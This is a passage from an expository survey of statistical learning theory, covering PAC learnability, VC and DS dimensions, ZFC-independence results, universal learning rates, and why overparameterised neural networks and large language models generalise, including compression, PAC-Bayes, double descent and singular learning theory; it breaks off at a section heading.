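
Under the i.i.d. assumption, new cases are drawn independently from the same distribution as the old ones and may repeat them. If all eight strings are equally likely, a table with six correct entries has a true risk of at most 1/4, because it can be wrong only on the other two strings. People would not ordinarily say that a learner generalises because it recognises cases it has already seen. The assumption also excludes the trainer's procedure in that example, which was to withhold two strings and then test the program on only those.

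*Uniform convergence* captures the idea that performance on the sample is a good guide to performance on new cases. A set H of rules, the *hypothesis class*, has this property if for every ε and δ between 0 and 1 there is a sample size beyond which, for every distribution D,

P[|L_D(h) − L_S(h)| ≤ ε for all h in H at once] ≥ 1 − δ.

The law of large numbers applies only to a rule chosen before seeing the data, but a learner chooses its rule afterwards. If 1,024 people each toss a fair coin ten times, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets ten heads. Concluding that this person is skilled at tossing heads is the same mistake as trusting whichever of many rules happened to fit the data best.

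*PAC learnability* (for "probably approximately correct") captures the reliability of the method. H is PAC learnable if there are a learner A and a function m_H(ε, δ) such that for every distribution D and every sample size m ≥ m_H(ε, δ),

P[L_D(A(S)) ≤ min L_D(h) + ε] ≥ 1 − δ,

where the minimum is over all h in H. This definition concerns all the samples the learner might have received, so it is close to Ben's demand that the program should have succeeded whichever strings the trainer had withheld. Success is relative to H. If the best rule in H has a risk of 0.4, a learner that reaches 0.41 has done well.

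Valiant's own version was stricter in some respects, requiring that the learned rule give no false positives and that the learner finish in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. He also used one number for both tolerances. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) separated them into ε and δ.

Some researchers use "generalise" more narrowly. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) defines a learner as generalising if the expected gap between the empirical and true risks of its output tends to 0 as the sample grows. A learner that ignores its data and always returns the same rule generalises in this sense, but it learns nothing. A learner can also learn without generalising, for example if it finds a good rule and then changes the rule's answer on every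 training input to a wrong one. If each single input has probability zero, the true risk stays low while the empirical risk is 1.

### A bound for finite classes

PAC learnability is easy to prove when H is finite and contains a rule with true risk 0. The learner returns any rule that fits the whole sample. It fails only if some bad rule, with a true risk above ε, also happens to fit. A given bad rule labels one example correctly with probability less than 1 − ε, and all m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, and there are at most |H| bad rules. Therefore

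P(failure) ≤ |H|(1 − ε)^m ≤ |H|e^(−εm),

which is at most δ whenever

m ≥ ln(|H|/δ)/ε.

With 2²⁰ rules (about a million), ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 369.4, so 370 examples suffice. Doubling the number of rules adds only about 14 examples, because |H| appears inside a logarithm. The proof assumes nothing about the distribution or the form of the rules.

A bound this general can be loose. For the 256 rules on three-bit strings, it requires 204 examples. If the strings are equally likely, 51 are enough, because the probability that all eight strings have appeared by then is above 99%.

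Sterkenburg (2026) warns in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that the guarantee applies before the learner draws its sample. The theorem only limits how often misleading samples occur, so if all 370 examples turn out to be copies of the same string, no one should be 99% confident in the resulting rule.

A small number of examples also does not imply a short computation. There are finitely many logical circuits of a given size, so by the bound, a manageable number of examples is enough to learn one. But Valiant pointed out that if certain strong ciphers exist, no learner can find a good approximation to every such circuit in polynomial time. Most later work, including the theorems below, leaves out computing time.

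### Counting labellings instead of rules

For an infinite class, ln |H| is infinite and the bound is useless, but learning may still be possible. Blumer and colleagues give the example of "medium build", which they define for men as weighing between 150 and 185 pounds and being between 5′4″ and 6′0″ tall. On a chart of weight against height, this is a rectangle. Their learner returns the smallest rectangle with sides parallel to the axes that contains all the positive examples.

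This rectangle always lies inside the true one, so the learner errs only in the margin between them. We can draw a strip along each inner edge of the true rectangle, wide enough that a random example lands in it with probability ε/4. If every strip contains an example, the learner's rectangle reaches into all four, so its risk is below ε. Any one strip contains none of the m examples with probability at most (1 − ε/4)^m, so (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples are enough to keep the risk below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is 480 examples, even though there are infinitely many possible rectangles.

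This argument depends on the shape of rectangles. The general method is to count the ways the rules in H can label a finite set of inputs. H *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s, some rule in H produces that labelling. The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* of H is the size of the largest set that H shatters, or infinity if H shatters sets of every finite size.

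- *Thresholds* label a number 1 if it is at least t. They can give a single point either label. With two points they can't label the smaller 1 and the larger 0, so the VC dimension is 1.
- *Intervals* label a number 1 if it lies between two endpoints. They can label two points in all four ways, but with three points they can't label the outer two 1 and the middle one 0. The VC dimension is 2.
- *Half-planes* label all points on one side of a line 1. They can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways. If one of four points lies inside the triangle of the others or on its edge, no half-plane contains the other three and excludes that one. Otherwise the four points form a quadrilateral with crossing diagonals, and no half-plane contains two opposite corners and excludes the other two. The VC dimension is 3.

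Shattering d points takes at least 2^d rules, so a finite class has a VC dimension of at most log₂ |H|. The million rules above have a VC dimension of at most 20.

In these three examples the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters, since a threshold has one, an interval two, and a half-plane three. But counting parameters does not always measure the flexibility of a class, because a family with one parameter can have infinite VC dimension. An example is the family with parameter α whose rules label x as 1 if sin(αx) > 0 and as 0 otherwise. Suppose the inputs 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 should be labelled 1, 0 and 1. With α = 101π, the values of αx are 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π, whose sines are positive, negative and positive. In general, any labelling of the inputs 0.1, 0.01, …, 10^(−m) can be produced by setting α = π(1 + Σ 10^i), where the sum is over all i for which the i-th label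 should be 0. This works for every m, so the VC dimension is infinite. A learner with this family can fit whatever labels it sees on these inputs, so the fit is no evidence about the next input's label.

### The fundamental theorem

For binary classification, the *fundamental theorem of statistical learning* states that four conditions on a class H are equivalent (under mild technical assumptions):

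- H has the uniform convergence property.
- H is PAC learnable.
- Every learner that picks a rule in H with the lowest empirical risk PAC learns H. This method is *empirical risk minimisation*.
- H has a finite VC dimension.

The number of examples needed also depends on the VC dimension d. Blumer and colleagues proved that when H contains a perfect rule, a sufficient number of examples is the larger of (4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε). With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that gives 3,851 examples for half-planes and 5,135 for rectangles, whose VC dimension is 4. The figure for rectangles is more than ten times the 480 from the direct argument. If H may lack a perfect rule, the number needed grows like (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², so halving the tolerated error roughly quadruples the number needed.

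The proof that a finite VC dimension implies uniform convergence uses an imaginary second sample of m examples. If some rule's empirical risk is far from its true risk, its error rates on the two samples will probably differ too. Comparing these rates involves only 2m inputs. There are 2^(2m) conceivable ways to label them, but the number that a class of VC dimension d can produce grows no faster than m^d. For example, of the 1,024 conceivable labellings of ten points on a line, thresholds can produce only 11 and intervals only 56. Since both samples come from the same distribution, randomly swapping paired examples between them changes no probabilities. For any one labelling, the chance that such swaps produce a large difference shrinks exponentially with m. The chance that this happens for at least one labelling is at most that chance multiplied by the number of labellings, which grows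 only polynomially, so it tends to 0 as m grows.

Empirical risk minimisation then works for a simple reason. Let ĥ be the rule it picks and h* the best rule in H. If every empirical risk is within ε of the true risk, then

L_D(ĥ) ≤ L_S(ĥ) + ε ≤ L_S(h*) + ε ≤ L_D(h*) + 2ε.

The middle step holds because ĥ has the lowest empirical risk.

In the other direction, suppose the VC dimension is infinite. For any sample size m, take 2m inputs that H shatters, make them equally likely, and toss a coin to choose the correct label for each. The learner sees at most half of the inputs, and on the rest it is wrong half the time on average. Its average risk is therefore at least 1/4, and for at least one choice of labels its expected risk must be that high, although H contains a perfect rule for those labels. For that choice, the risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, however large m is. (This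 is a version of the no-free-lunch theorems, which a later section covers.)

The agreement between these definitions is good evidence that they reflect more than their authors' choices, at least in binary classification. It doesn't show that the theorem explains every successful learner, and neural networks that can fit random labels are hard to explain with it. The definitions also stop agreeing when one changes the measure of error, the set of labels or the order in which the distribution and the sample size are fixed.

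### Learning without uniform convergence

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues studied Vapnik's more general framework, in which a hypothesis h has a loss on each example and the learner tries to minimise the expected loss. In one of their problems, the learner must locate the centre of a distribution in a space with infinitely many coordinates by choosing a vector h of length at most 1. In each example, each coordinate is hidden with probability 1/2, and the loss is the distance between h and the data point, measured only on the visible coordinates.

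Suppose the data point is always 0. After any finite number of examples, there is almost surely a coordinate that was hidden in all of them. The vector with a 1 in that coordinate and 0 elsewhere has an empirical risk of 0, but its true risk is 1/2, because the coordinate is visible in a new example half the time. Uniform convergence therefore fails, and a learner that minimises empirical risk may return this vector. In a modified version of the problem, the vector with the lowest empirical risk is unique, so the learner must return it, and its true risk is at least 1/2, compared with 0.01 for the zero vector.

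The problem is still learnable. The learner can add a penalty (λ/2)‖h‖² for long vectors and reduce λ at a suitable rate as the sample grows. This works because the penalty makes the learner *stable*. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance between hypotheses, replacing one of the m examples changes the loss of the learner's output on any example by at most about 4L²/(λm). Uniform convergence still fails, since some vectors have empirical and true risks that differ by 1/2 at every sample size.

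Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a problem in this framework is learnable exactly when some stable learner comes ever closer to minimising empirical risk as the sample grows. Stability captures another part of the ordinary meaning of "generalise", that a general conclusion should not depend on any single example. Unlike uniform convergence, which is a property of a class, stability is a property of a learner. Researchers have proposed many definitions of stability, not all of them comparable.

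### More than two labels

An image classifier may choose among thousands of labels, and theorists often allow infinitely many. In the late 1980s B. K. Natarajan extended the VC dimension to more than two labels. In his definition, a class shatters a set of inputs if each input can be given two different labels such that, for every way of choosing one of the two for each input, some function in the class produces those choices. The *Natarajan dimension* is the size of the largest set the class shatters. When the number of labels is bounded, a class is learnable exactly when this dimension is finite. Natarajan asked whether the same is true when the number of labels is unbounded.

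Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues (2022) proved in *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability* that a finite Natarajan dimension does not guarantee learnability when there are infinitely many labels. A small example shows a difficulty that the Natarajan dimension does not measure. Suppose there are two inputs, three labels (A, B and C), and six possible rules, which label the inputs AA, AB, BB, BC, CC and CA. The rules never include all four combinations of two labels for the first input with two labels for the second, so the Natarajan dimension is 1. Yet a learner who knows the label of one input still has two possibilities for the other. Averaged over the six rules, any learner gets the hidden label wrong half the time, just as it would if all four combinations of two labels were possible.

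Brukhim and colleagues call such a set a *pseudo-cube*, meaning a finite, non-empty set of labellings in which, for each labelling and each input, another labelling in the set differs from it at that input only. The *DS dimension*, which Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz introduced in 2014, is the largest number of inputs on which the class contains a pseudo-cube. With two labels, it equals the VC dimension. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz proved that every learnable class has a finite DS dimension. Brukhim and colleagues proved the converse, and used a construction from topology to build an unlearnable class with Natarajan dimension 1 and infinite DS dimension. The definition of a pseudo-cube must require the set to be finite. Brukhim and colleagues describe a learnable class in which every rule has such a neighbour at every input, but only because the chain of neighbours never ends.

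*On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning* (2025) distinguishes two properties a dimension can have. It can be finite for exactly the learnable classes, and it can also appear in both the upper and lower bounds on the number of examples needed. The VC dimension has both properties. For DS dimension d and n examples, Brukhim and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error that scales as d^(3/2)/n, while the argument from pseudo-cubes gives a lower bound proportional to d/n, so their theorem left a gap between the two bounds.

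Empirical risk minimisation also stops being reliable. Suppose that for each set A of inputs, one rule answers "A" on the members of A and "none" on everything else. A sensible learner answers "none" until a set's name appears among the labels, and the name then identifies the rule. But if every label so far is "none", the rule for the set of all unseen inputs also fits the sample. Empirical risk minimisation can choose that rule, and will then be wrong about every new input if "none" is always the right answer.

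Ben's idea that learning means finding something shorter than the list of examples can also be made exact. In a *sample compression scheme*, the learner keeps a bounded number of examples and reconstructs from them a rule that fits the whole sample. For intervals, the smallest and largest positive examples are enough. With two labels, the classes with such a scheme are exactly those of finite VC dimension, so the same classes are learnable under Ada's definition and Ben's. *Multiclass Learnability Does Not Imply Sample Compression* (2023) shows that the two definitions can give different answers when the number of labels is unlimited.

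### When the axioms of mathematics do not decide

In 2019 Shai Ben-David and four co-authors described a learning problem whose learnability can be neither proved nor disproved from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms* (Taylor, 2019) explains the result. In the problem, an unknown distribution puts all its probability on a finite or countable set of numbers between 0 and 1. From a random sample, the learner must return a finite set of numbers whose probability is close to the highest any finite set can have.

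If the numbers were positive whole numbers, the learner could return 1, 2, …, M, where M is the largest number in the sample. This finite set probably contains most of the weight. The method fails for real numbers between 0 and 1, because infinitely many of them lie below any positive M. But if the *continuum hypothesis* holds, meaning that no infinite size lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers, then the real numbers can be reordered so that each has only countably many predecessors. The learner takes the sampled number that comes last in this ordering, lists its predecessors, and returns that number and the list up to the point where every other sampled number has appeared. The result is finite, contains the whole sample and depends on only two of the sampled numbers, which is enough for a learning guarantee. If the real numbers instead form a sufficiently large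 infinite set, no learner succeeds, and ZFC is compatible with both cases.

It follows that no dimension like the VC dimension can characterise learnability in this general framework. Ben-David and his co-authors showed this for every dimension with *finite character*, meaning that whenever the dimension is at least d, that bound can be verified from finitely many inputs and rules. For the VC dimension, a shattered set of d inputs and the rules that label it are enough.

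An obvious reply is that a learner here can be any function from samples to sets, not just an algorithm, and that no program could follow the unusual ordering of the real numbers. *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (2022) therefore distinguishes between questions that the axioms cannot settle and problems that no program can solve. Both occur even in binary classification, as *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) showed. For example, a class can be defined so that its VC dimension keeps growing for as long as some program runs, so deciding whether the class is learnable means deciding whether the program ever stops. The lack of a program that decides learnability is a much smaller problem for the definition, because finite VC dimension still characterises learnability, even though nobody can always work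 out whether it is finite.

*Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) brought the independence result much closer to ordinary PAC learning. The learner sees only positive examples but must also do well on negative ones, and the rule it returns must belong to the class. The rectangle learner meets both conditions, because it uses no negative examples and always returns a rectangle. In the new problem, the class has VC dimension 2 and contains two kinds of rule. The first kind labels a single point 1, and there is one such rule for every point. The second kind labels 1 only the members of an infinite set A and one extra point b_j, called the rule's marker, and there is one such rule for each j.

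If all the examples come from A, the learner must either include a marker or return a single point, which misses most of A. A learner that chooses at random among the first 1,000 markers is safe, because any particular wrong marker has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included. A deterministic learner must base its choice on the sample. If A is large enough, an infinite version of Ramsey's theorem yields an infinite part of A on which the learner chooses the same marker for every sample without repetitions. An opponent can then give that marker a large probability and make it negative. For an A of one particular infinite size, ZFC does not determine whether some deterministic learner avoids this failure.

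The sets involved are very large. Ben-David and colleagues also proved that on every countable domain, and on many uncountable ones, three combinatorial conditions determine within ZFC whether a deterministic learner exists. Any input a computer can store belongs to a countable domain, so although the result rules out a single characterisation for all domains, it gives no reason to doubt the theory for the inputs that actual learners receive.

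### Fixing the distribution first

PAC learning requires one sample size that works for every distribution. In effect, an opponent may look at the sample size and then choose the worst distribution for it. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, object that in practice the source of the data stays the same while the learner collects more examples. They therefore fix the distribution first. In their definition, a class is learnable at rate R if some learner satisfies, for every distribution D for which the class contains rules of arbitrarily small risk,

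expected true risk after n examples ≤ C · R(cn) for all n,

where the positive constants C and c may depend on D.

"A Theory of Universal Learning" proves that for every class with at least three rules, the optimal risk falls exponentially, like e^(−n), falls like 1/n, or can fall arbitrarily slowly. A game determines whether the exponential rate is possible. In each round, an opponent names an input, the learner predicts its label, and the opponent declares the prediction wrong. The game continues as long as some rule in the class fits all the answers so far. The exponential rate is possible exactly when the opponent has no strategy that keeps the game going forever. With thresholds on the real line, the opponent has such a strategy, because it can always name a point between the largest input labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. With thresholds on the positive whole numbers, the learner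 can start by predicting 0. When the opponent declares this wrong, the number must have the label 1, so the threshold is at or below it. Only finitely many thresholds are then possible, and the learner can force the game to end by predicting with one of the remaining thresholds each time.

In the slowest case, the opponent names k inputs at once at step k, and all 2^k labellings of them must still be possible. If it has a plan for doing this forever, no rate holds for every distribution.

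| Class of rules | VC dimension | PAC learnable | Best rate for a fixed distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on the whole numbers | 1 | Yes | Exponential |
| Thresholds on the real line | 1 | Yes | 1/n |
| Any subset of one block, with blocks of 1, 2, 3, … inputs | Infinite | No | Exponential |
| The two preceding classes side by side | Infinite | No | 1/n |
| All (measurable) rules on the real line | Infinite | No | Arbitrarily slow |

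The class of blocks shows most clearly how much the definitions differ. The class shatters every block, and blocks can be arbitrarily large, so its VC dimension is infinite, and an opponent who knows the sample size can always choose a larger block. But once the distribution is fixed, a learner can answer 0 until it sees a positive example, which identifies the block and leaves only finitely many rules.

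Someone deciding how many examples to collect needs the PAC guarantee, because the constants C and c in the universal rates depend on an unknown distribution. An exponential rate is therefore compatible with needing ten examples or ten million. The universal rates are more useful for explaining the shape of a learning curve from one source of data, because the PAC bound describes only the worst case at each sample size.

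The choice of definition also affects the choice of learner. For PAC learning in binary classification, any rule that minimises empirical risk works. But Bousquet and colleagues found classes that can be learned at an exponential rate, even though some learners that minimise empirical risk are arbitrarily slow on them. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) showed that empirical risk minimisation has four possible rates: the original three and log(n)/n. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) extended the original three rates to problems with any bounded number of labels.

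## Does that definition explain why neural networks generalise?

A *neural network* computes its output through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, called *weights* or *parameters*. The usual training method, *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), repeatedly takes a few examples and changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error on them. Many networks have more weights than training examples and still have a low true risk, so they generalise by the standard definition. The fundamental theorem would explain why if their VC dimension were small compared with the number of examples, but a 2016 experiment gave strong evidence that it is not.

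### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on correct labels and then on random labels, with the same training settings. They used CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images in 10 classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. The error rates below come from runs without the usual measures against overfitting, such as penalties on large weights.

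| Network and dataset | Training error, true labels | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | 0% | 14.25% | 0% | 90.22% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR10 | 0% | 23.93% | 0.18% | 90.14% |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR10 | 0% | 49.49% | 0.66% | 89.39% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 0.47% | 40.20% | 4.80% | 99.89% |

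When the networks were trained on random labels, their test error was necessarily the same as that of guessing. Their ability to fit the training labels was surprising, since they could only do so by memorising them.

The VC dimension is a property of the class of rules a network can represent, so it is the same in both runs and cannot explain why one has a test error of 14% and the other 90%. It is also very large. Zhang and colleagues constructed a two-layer network with 2n + d weights that can fit any labels for n inputs of d numbers each. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR10, cropped to 2,352 numbers each, that takes 102,352 weights, and the small Inception network had 1.6 million. For a class with two labels and a VC dimension of 50,000, the bound of Blumer and colleagues requires about 18 million examples to guarantee a risk of at most 14.25%. *Rademacher complexity*, which measures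 how closely the best rule in a class matches random labels on average, is near its maximum of 1 and gives no useful bound either.

The theorem still holds. It concerns guarantees that hold for every distribution, and a very flexible class has to fail on some distributions, including random labels. The theorem doesn't imply that the same class fails on photographs with correct labels. For these networks, the capacity bounds are true but uninformative, because they permit any error rate.

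### Uniform convergence over what training finds

Uniform convergence can fail even when we ignore the rules that a network could represent but training never finds. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) showed this in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. They restricted the set of rules as far as possible, keeping only those that the training method returns on typical samples from the distribution in question.

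In the paper's main example, each input has a signal part, which depends only on its label, and a noise part, made of very many random coordinates. A linear classifier learns from m examples in one pass of gradient descent. Its score on an input, multiplied by the correct label (+1 or −1), is positive when its answer is correct. The signal always contributes 4 to this product. On a training input, the noise adds about 32, because the learned weights contain a copy of that input's noise, and the total is about 36. The noise in a new input is almost unrelated to the weights, so the total is about 4 and the answer is still correct. But if the sign of the noise is reversed in every training input, the total becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, and the same classifier gets all of them wrong.

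The reversed dataset is exactly as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric. Uniform convergence requires a single collection of typical samples on which all the remaining hypotheses have similar empirical and true risks. Any such collection contains some sample and its reversal. The classifier learned from the original sample has a true risk near 0 but an empirical risk of 1 on its reversal, so even the tightest uniform convergence bound is close to 1.

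Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell whether a point in 1,000 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.1. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every moved point, although it did well on fresh test points.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that one can apply uniform convergence to a *surrogate*, a predictor close to the learned one. In linear regression, for example, the surrogate is what the learner would have found if the training labels had contained no noise. They proved uniform convergence for the surrogates and bounded the difference between surrogate and learned predictor by other means. Uniform convergence can therefore still be part of the explanation, but not all of it.

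Another reply is to require uniform convergence only over hypotheses with zero error on the sample at hand. Nagarajan and Kolter's classifier errs on every reversed example, so it no longer counts when the reversed dataset is the sample. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) proved that this weaker property holds in one noisy problem where the ordinary version fails. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended the result to linear regression with Gaussian data in general. With high probability, every weight vector w of length at most B that fits all m examples exactly satisfies

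expected squared error of w ≤ (1 + γ) B²T/m,

where T is the average squared length of an input and γ tends to 0 as m grows. (B must be at least the length of the true weight vector.) Nagarajan and Kolter had noted that their argument applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit the gap between the risks in both directions. The replies therefore seem to narrow their conclusion without overturning it, and the proofs cover linear models rather than the networks that prompted the dispute.

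### Bounds that depend on the hypothesis

Other bounds charge a learner for the hypothesis it returns instead of the whole class. Suppose someone gives every hypothesis h in a countable class a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

The proof resembles the one for finite classes. For a single h, the probability that the true risk exceeds the empirical risk by more than t is at most e^(−2mt²). One chooses t separately for each h so that e^(−2mt²) = δP(h), and the probabilities then add up to at most δ. The weights P(h) need not reflect how likely each hypothesis is, and a poor choice of weights only loosens the bound.

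In a *compression bound*, P(h) is 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the number of bits in a file that describes h in a code fixed in advance. Calculating the bound then requires only the training error and the size of the file. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a file of 1,000 bits adds 0.08 to the training error and a file of 10,000 bits adds 0.26. The small Inception network's weights, stored as 32-bit numbers, would add 19, which makes the bound useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. So the bound depends on how far one can compress the trained network.

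This bound can distinguish between Zhang and colleagues' two runs. A list of 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, and a network that reproduces the list can't have a much shorter description. The added term is then at least about 1.07, so the bound guarantees nothing, which is the correct result for random labels. A network trained on true labels may have a much shorter description.

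*PAC-Bayes* bounds extend the idea to a learner that returns a probability distribution Q over hypotheses. The *Gibbs risk* of Q is the average risk of a hypothesis drawn from it. A standard form of the bound is

L_D(Q) ≤ L_S(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m),

where KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(h) ln(Q(h)/P(h)) measures how far Q departs from P. If 1,024 hypotheses do equally well and each has weight 2^(−20), picking one of them costs 20 bits, but spreading Q evenly over all of them costs only 10. Solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights are therefore cheaper.

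The resulting guarantees can be fairly tight. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, cites a 2022 bound by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues that limits the error on CIFAR10 of a model with millions of parameters to 16.6%, with at least 95% confidence.

### Values for large language models

A language model predicts the next *token* (a word or part of a word). Its loss, in nats, is −ln of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Tokens in a document are not independent, so early bounds treated whole documents as the examples. Because there were far fewer documents than parameters, these bounds required compressing the models so severely that they wrote poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) counts tokens instead, and obtains non-trivial bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B,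 which has 70 billion parameters.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, bound the gap between expected and training loss by

C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + q, with C ≈ (N/D) · b · ln 2.

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, b the bits stored per parameter, V the size of the vocabulary, Σ a measure of how much the loss varies between tokens, and q the loss added by rounding the parameters to b bits. When developers divide a fixed amount of computation optimally between model size and data, N/D stays near 1/20. For V = 50,000 and b = 3, Finzi and colleagues estimate the four terms at about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, or 1.8 nats in total. Adding a training loss of about 2 gives a bound of 3.8 nats, equivalent to choosing among 45 equally likely tokens, compared with about 7 for the training loss and 50,000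 for random guessing. Σ and q shrink as models grow, so the bound improves.

However, the expected loss in this bound keeps the contexts from the training text and redraws only the next token. Most people who ask whether a language model generalises are asking about new documents, so the formal definition is narrower than the concept it is meant to capture.

In the newest work, *Requential Coding* (2026), Qiu, Finzi and colleagues shorten the description by training a "student" model on text that it generates itself. At each step, a "teacher" trained on real data picks one of the student's candidate samples, and the description records only which one. Anyone with the same starting model and random seed can use these choices to rebuild the student. Recording the choices takes few bits when teacher and student nearly agree, and the whole description comes to about 1 bit per parameter for models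 trained with the optimal split of compute between model size and data. Qiu and colleagues report that this gives the best guarantees so far for models with billions of parameters, better than 4-bit rounding would give even if rounding didn't worsen the model's performance. In Finzi and colleagues' example, going from 3 bits per parameter to 1 would reduce the largest term from about 1.2 nats to 0.4. The guarantee applies to the student, which closely imitates the teacher.

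Two other papers apply such bounds to narrower tasks. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses a sharper PAC-Bayes formula for models that grade answers. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) considers models trained further on problems with checkable answers, and describes only how the weights have changed since the original training. Such a description can be very short, but it doesn't explain why the original model succeeds.

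### Benign overfitting and double descent

A predictor *interpolates* if it fits its training data exactly, including any noise, which textbooks long warned against. *Benign overfitting* means that an interpolating predictor does well anyway, but researchers use the term in two senses. Wilson applies it to any model that can fit pure noise but generalises well from structured data. Peter Bartlett and colleagues, who analysed linear regression in 2020, required the risk to approach the best possible value despite noisy training labels. Zhang and colleagues' networks satisfy Wilson's definition but probably not Bartlett's, since their test error rose steadily as the share of random labels increased.

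In linear regression with more features than examples, many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and gradient descent started from zero finds the shortest. Koehler and colleagues give conditions under which this solution is benign in the stricter sense. Split the directions in which the inputs vary into k strong ones and many weak ones. Let T₂ be the sum of the variances of the weak directions, and R₂ be T₂² divided by the sum of their squares, which equals the number of weak directions if they are all alike. The overfitting is benign if, as m grows,

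k/m → 0, ‖w*‖√(T₂/m) → 0 and m/R₂ → 0,

where ‖w*‖ is the length of the true weight vector. With 100 examples, one strong direction of variance 1, a million weak ones of variance one millionth each and ‖w*‖ = 1, the three quantities are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.0001. The predictor stores the noise in the weak directions, spread so thinly that it hardly affects a new input.

In *double descent*, test error first falls as a model grows, then rises as the model becomes barely able to fit the data exactly, and then falls again. The peak is easy to calculate for m examples when the labels are pure noise of variance 1 and the d features are independent standard Gaussians. The expected squared error from fitting the noise is d/(m − d − 1) when d is less than m − 1, and m/(d − m − 1) when d is greater than m + 1. With 100 examples, it is about 1 for 50 features, 10 for 90, 11 for 110, 1 for 200 and 0.11 for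 1,000. Near 100 features, there is little or no choice of solution, and an exact fit usually needs very large weights. With 1,000 features, many solutions fit the data exactly, and the shortest has small weights.

The length of the weight vector does not fully explain generalisation, though. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, preprocessing the images raised the length of the shortest solution from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error.

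### Effective dimension in singular learning theory

Both effects are further reasons not to measure a model's size by counting its parameters. Wilson explains double descent using an alternative measure, the *effective dimensionality* Σ hᵢ/(hᵢ + α), where the hᵢ are the curvatures of the loss at the trained weights and α is a small constant. It roughly counts the directions in which changing the weights clearly increases the loss. In both a neural network and a linear model, it rises as parameters are added until the model can fit the data exactly, and then falls.

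Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* defines an effective dimension by volume instead of curvature. Let V(ε) be the share of parameter settings, weighted by a prior, whose expected loss is within ε of the best. As ε shrinks, V(ε) scales as ε^λ, up to a constant factor and powers of ln(1/ε), where λ is the *learning coefficient*. If the loss is a quadratic bowl in d parameters, λ = d/2, so 2λ serves as an effective number of parameters. In neural networks, many settings can compute the same function, and λ can be much smaller than d/2.

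For example, let a network with two weights output a·tanh(bx). If the true function is 0, every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 fits it perfectly, and the excess loss near those lines is roughly proportional to a²b². The settings with a²b² below 0.0001 fill 5.6% of the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1. For a bowl-shaped loss a² + b², the share would be 0.008%. λ is 1/2 for the network, compared with 1 for the bowl-shaped loss, so the network's effective dimension is one. If the true function is 0.5·tanh(0.5x), only two settings fit it perfectly and the effective dimension is two. Unlike the VC dimension, the effective dimension therefore depends on the true function as well as the class. It also differs from effective dimensionality, which can vary between settings that compute the same function. Effective dimensionality is 0 at a = b = 0, where the loss has no curvature, but close to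 1 at a = 1, b = 0.

Watanabe proved that, under suitable conditions, the expected excess loss of a Bayesian learner is about λ/m for large m. The same λ appears in PAC-Bayes, where spreading Q over the settings within ε of the best gives a penalty of ln(1/V(ε)), which is roughly λ ln(1/ε). But SGD is not a Bayesian learner, and the theorem describes the limit of unlimited data, so researchers estimate a *local* learning coefficient around the weights found by training. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists as an open question whether such estimates can predict sudden changes in what a model can do.

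### Is a new definition needed?

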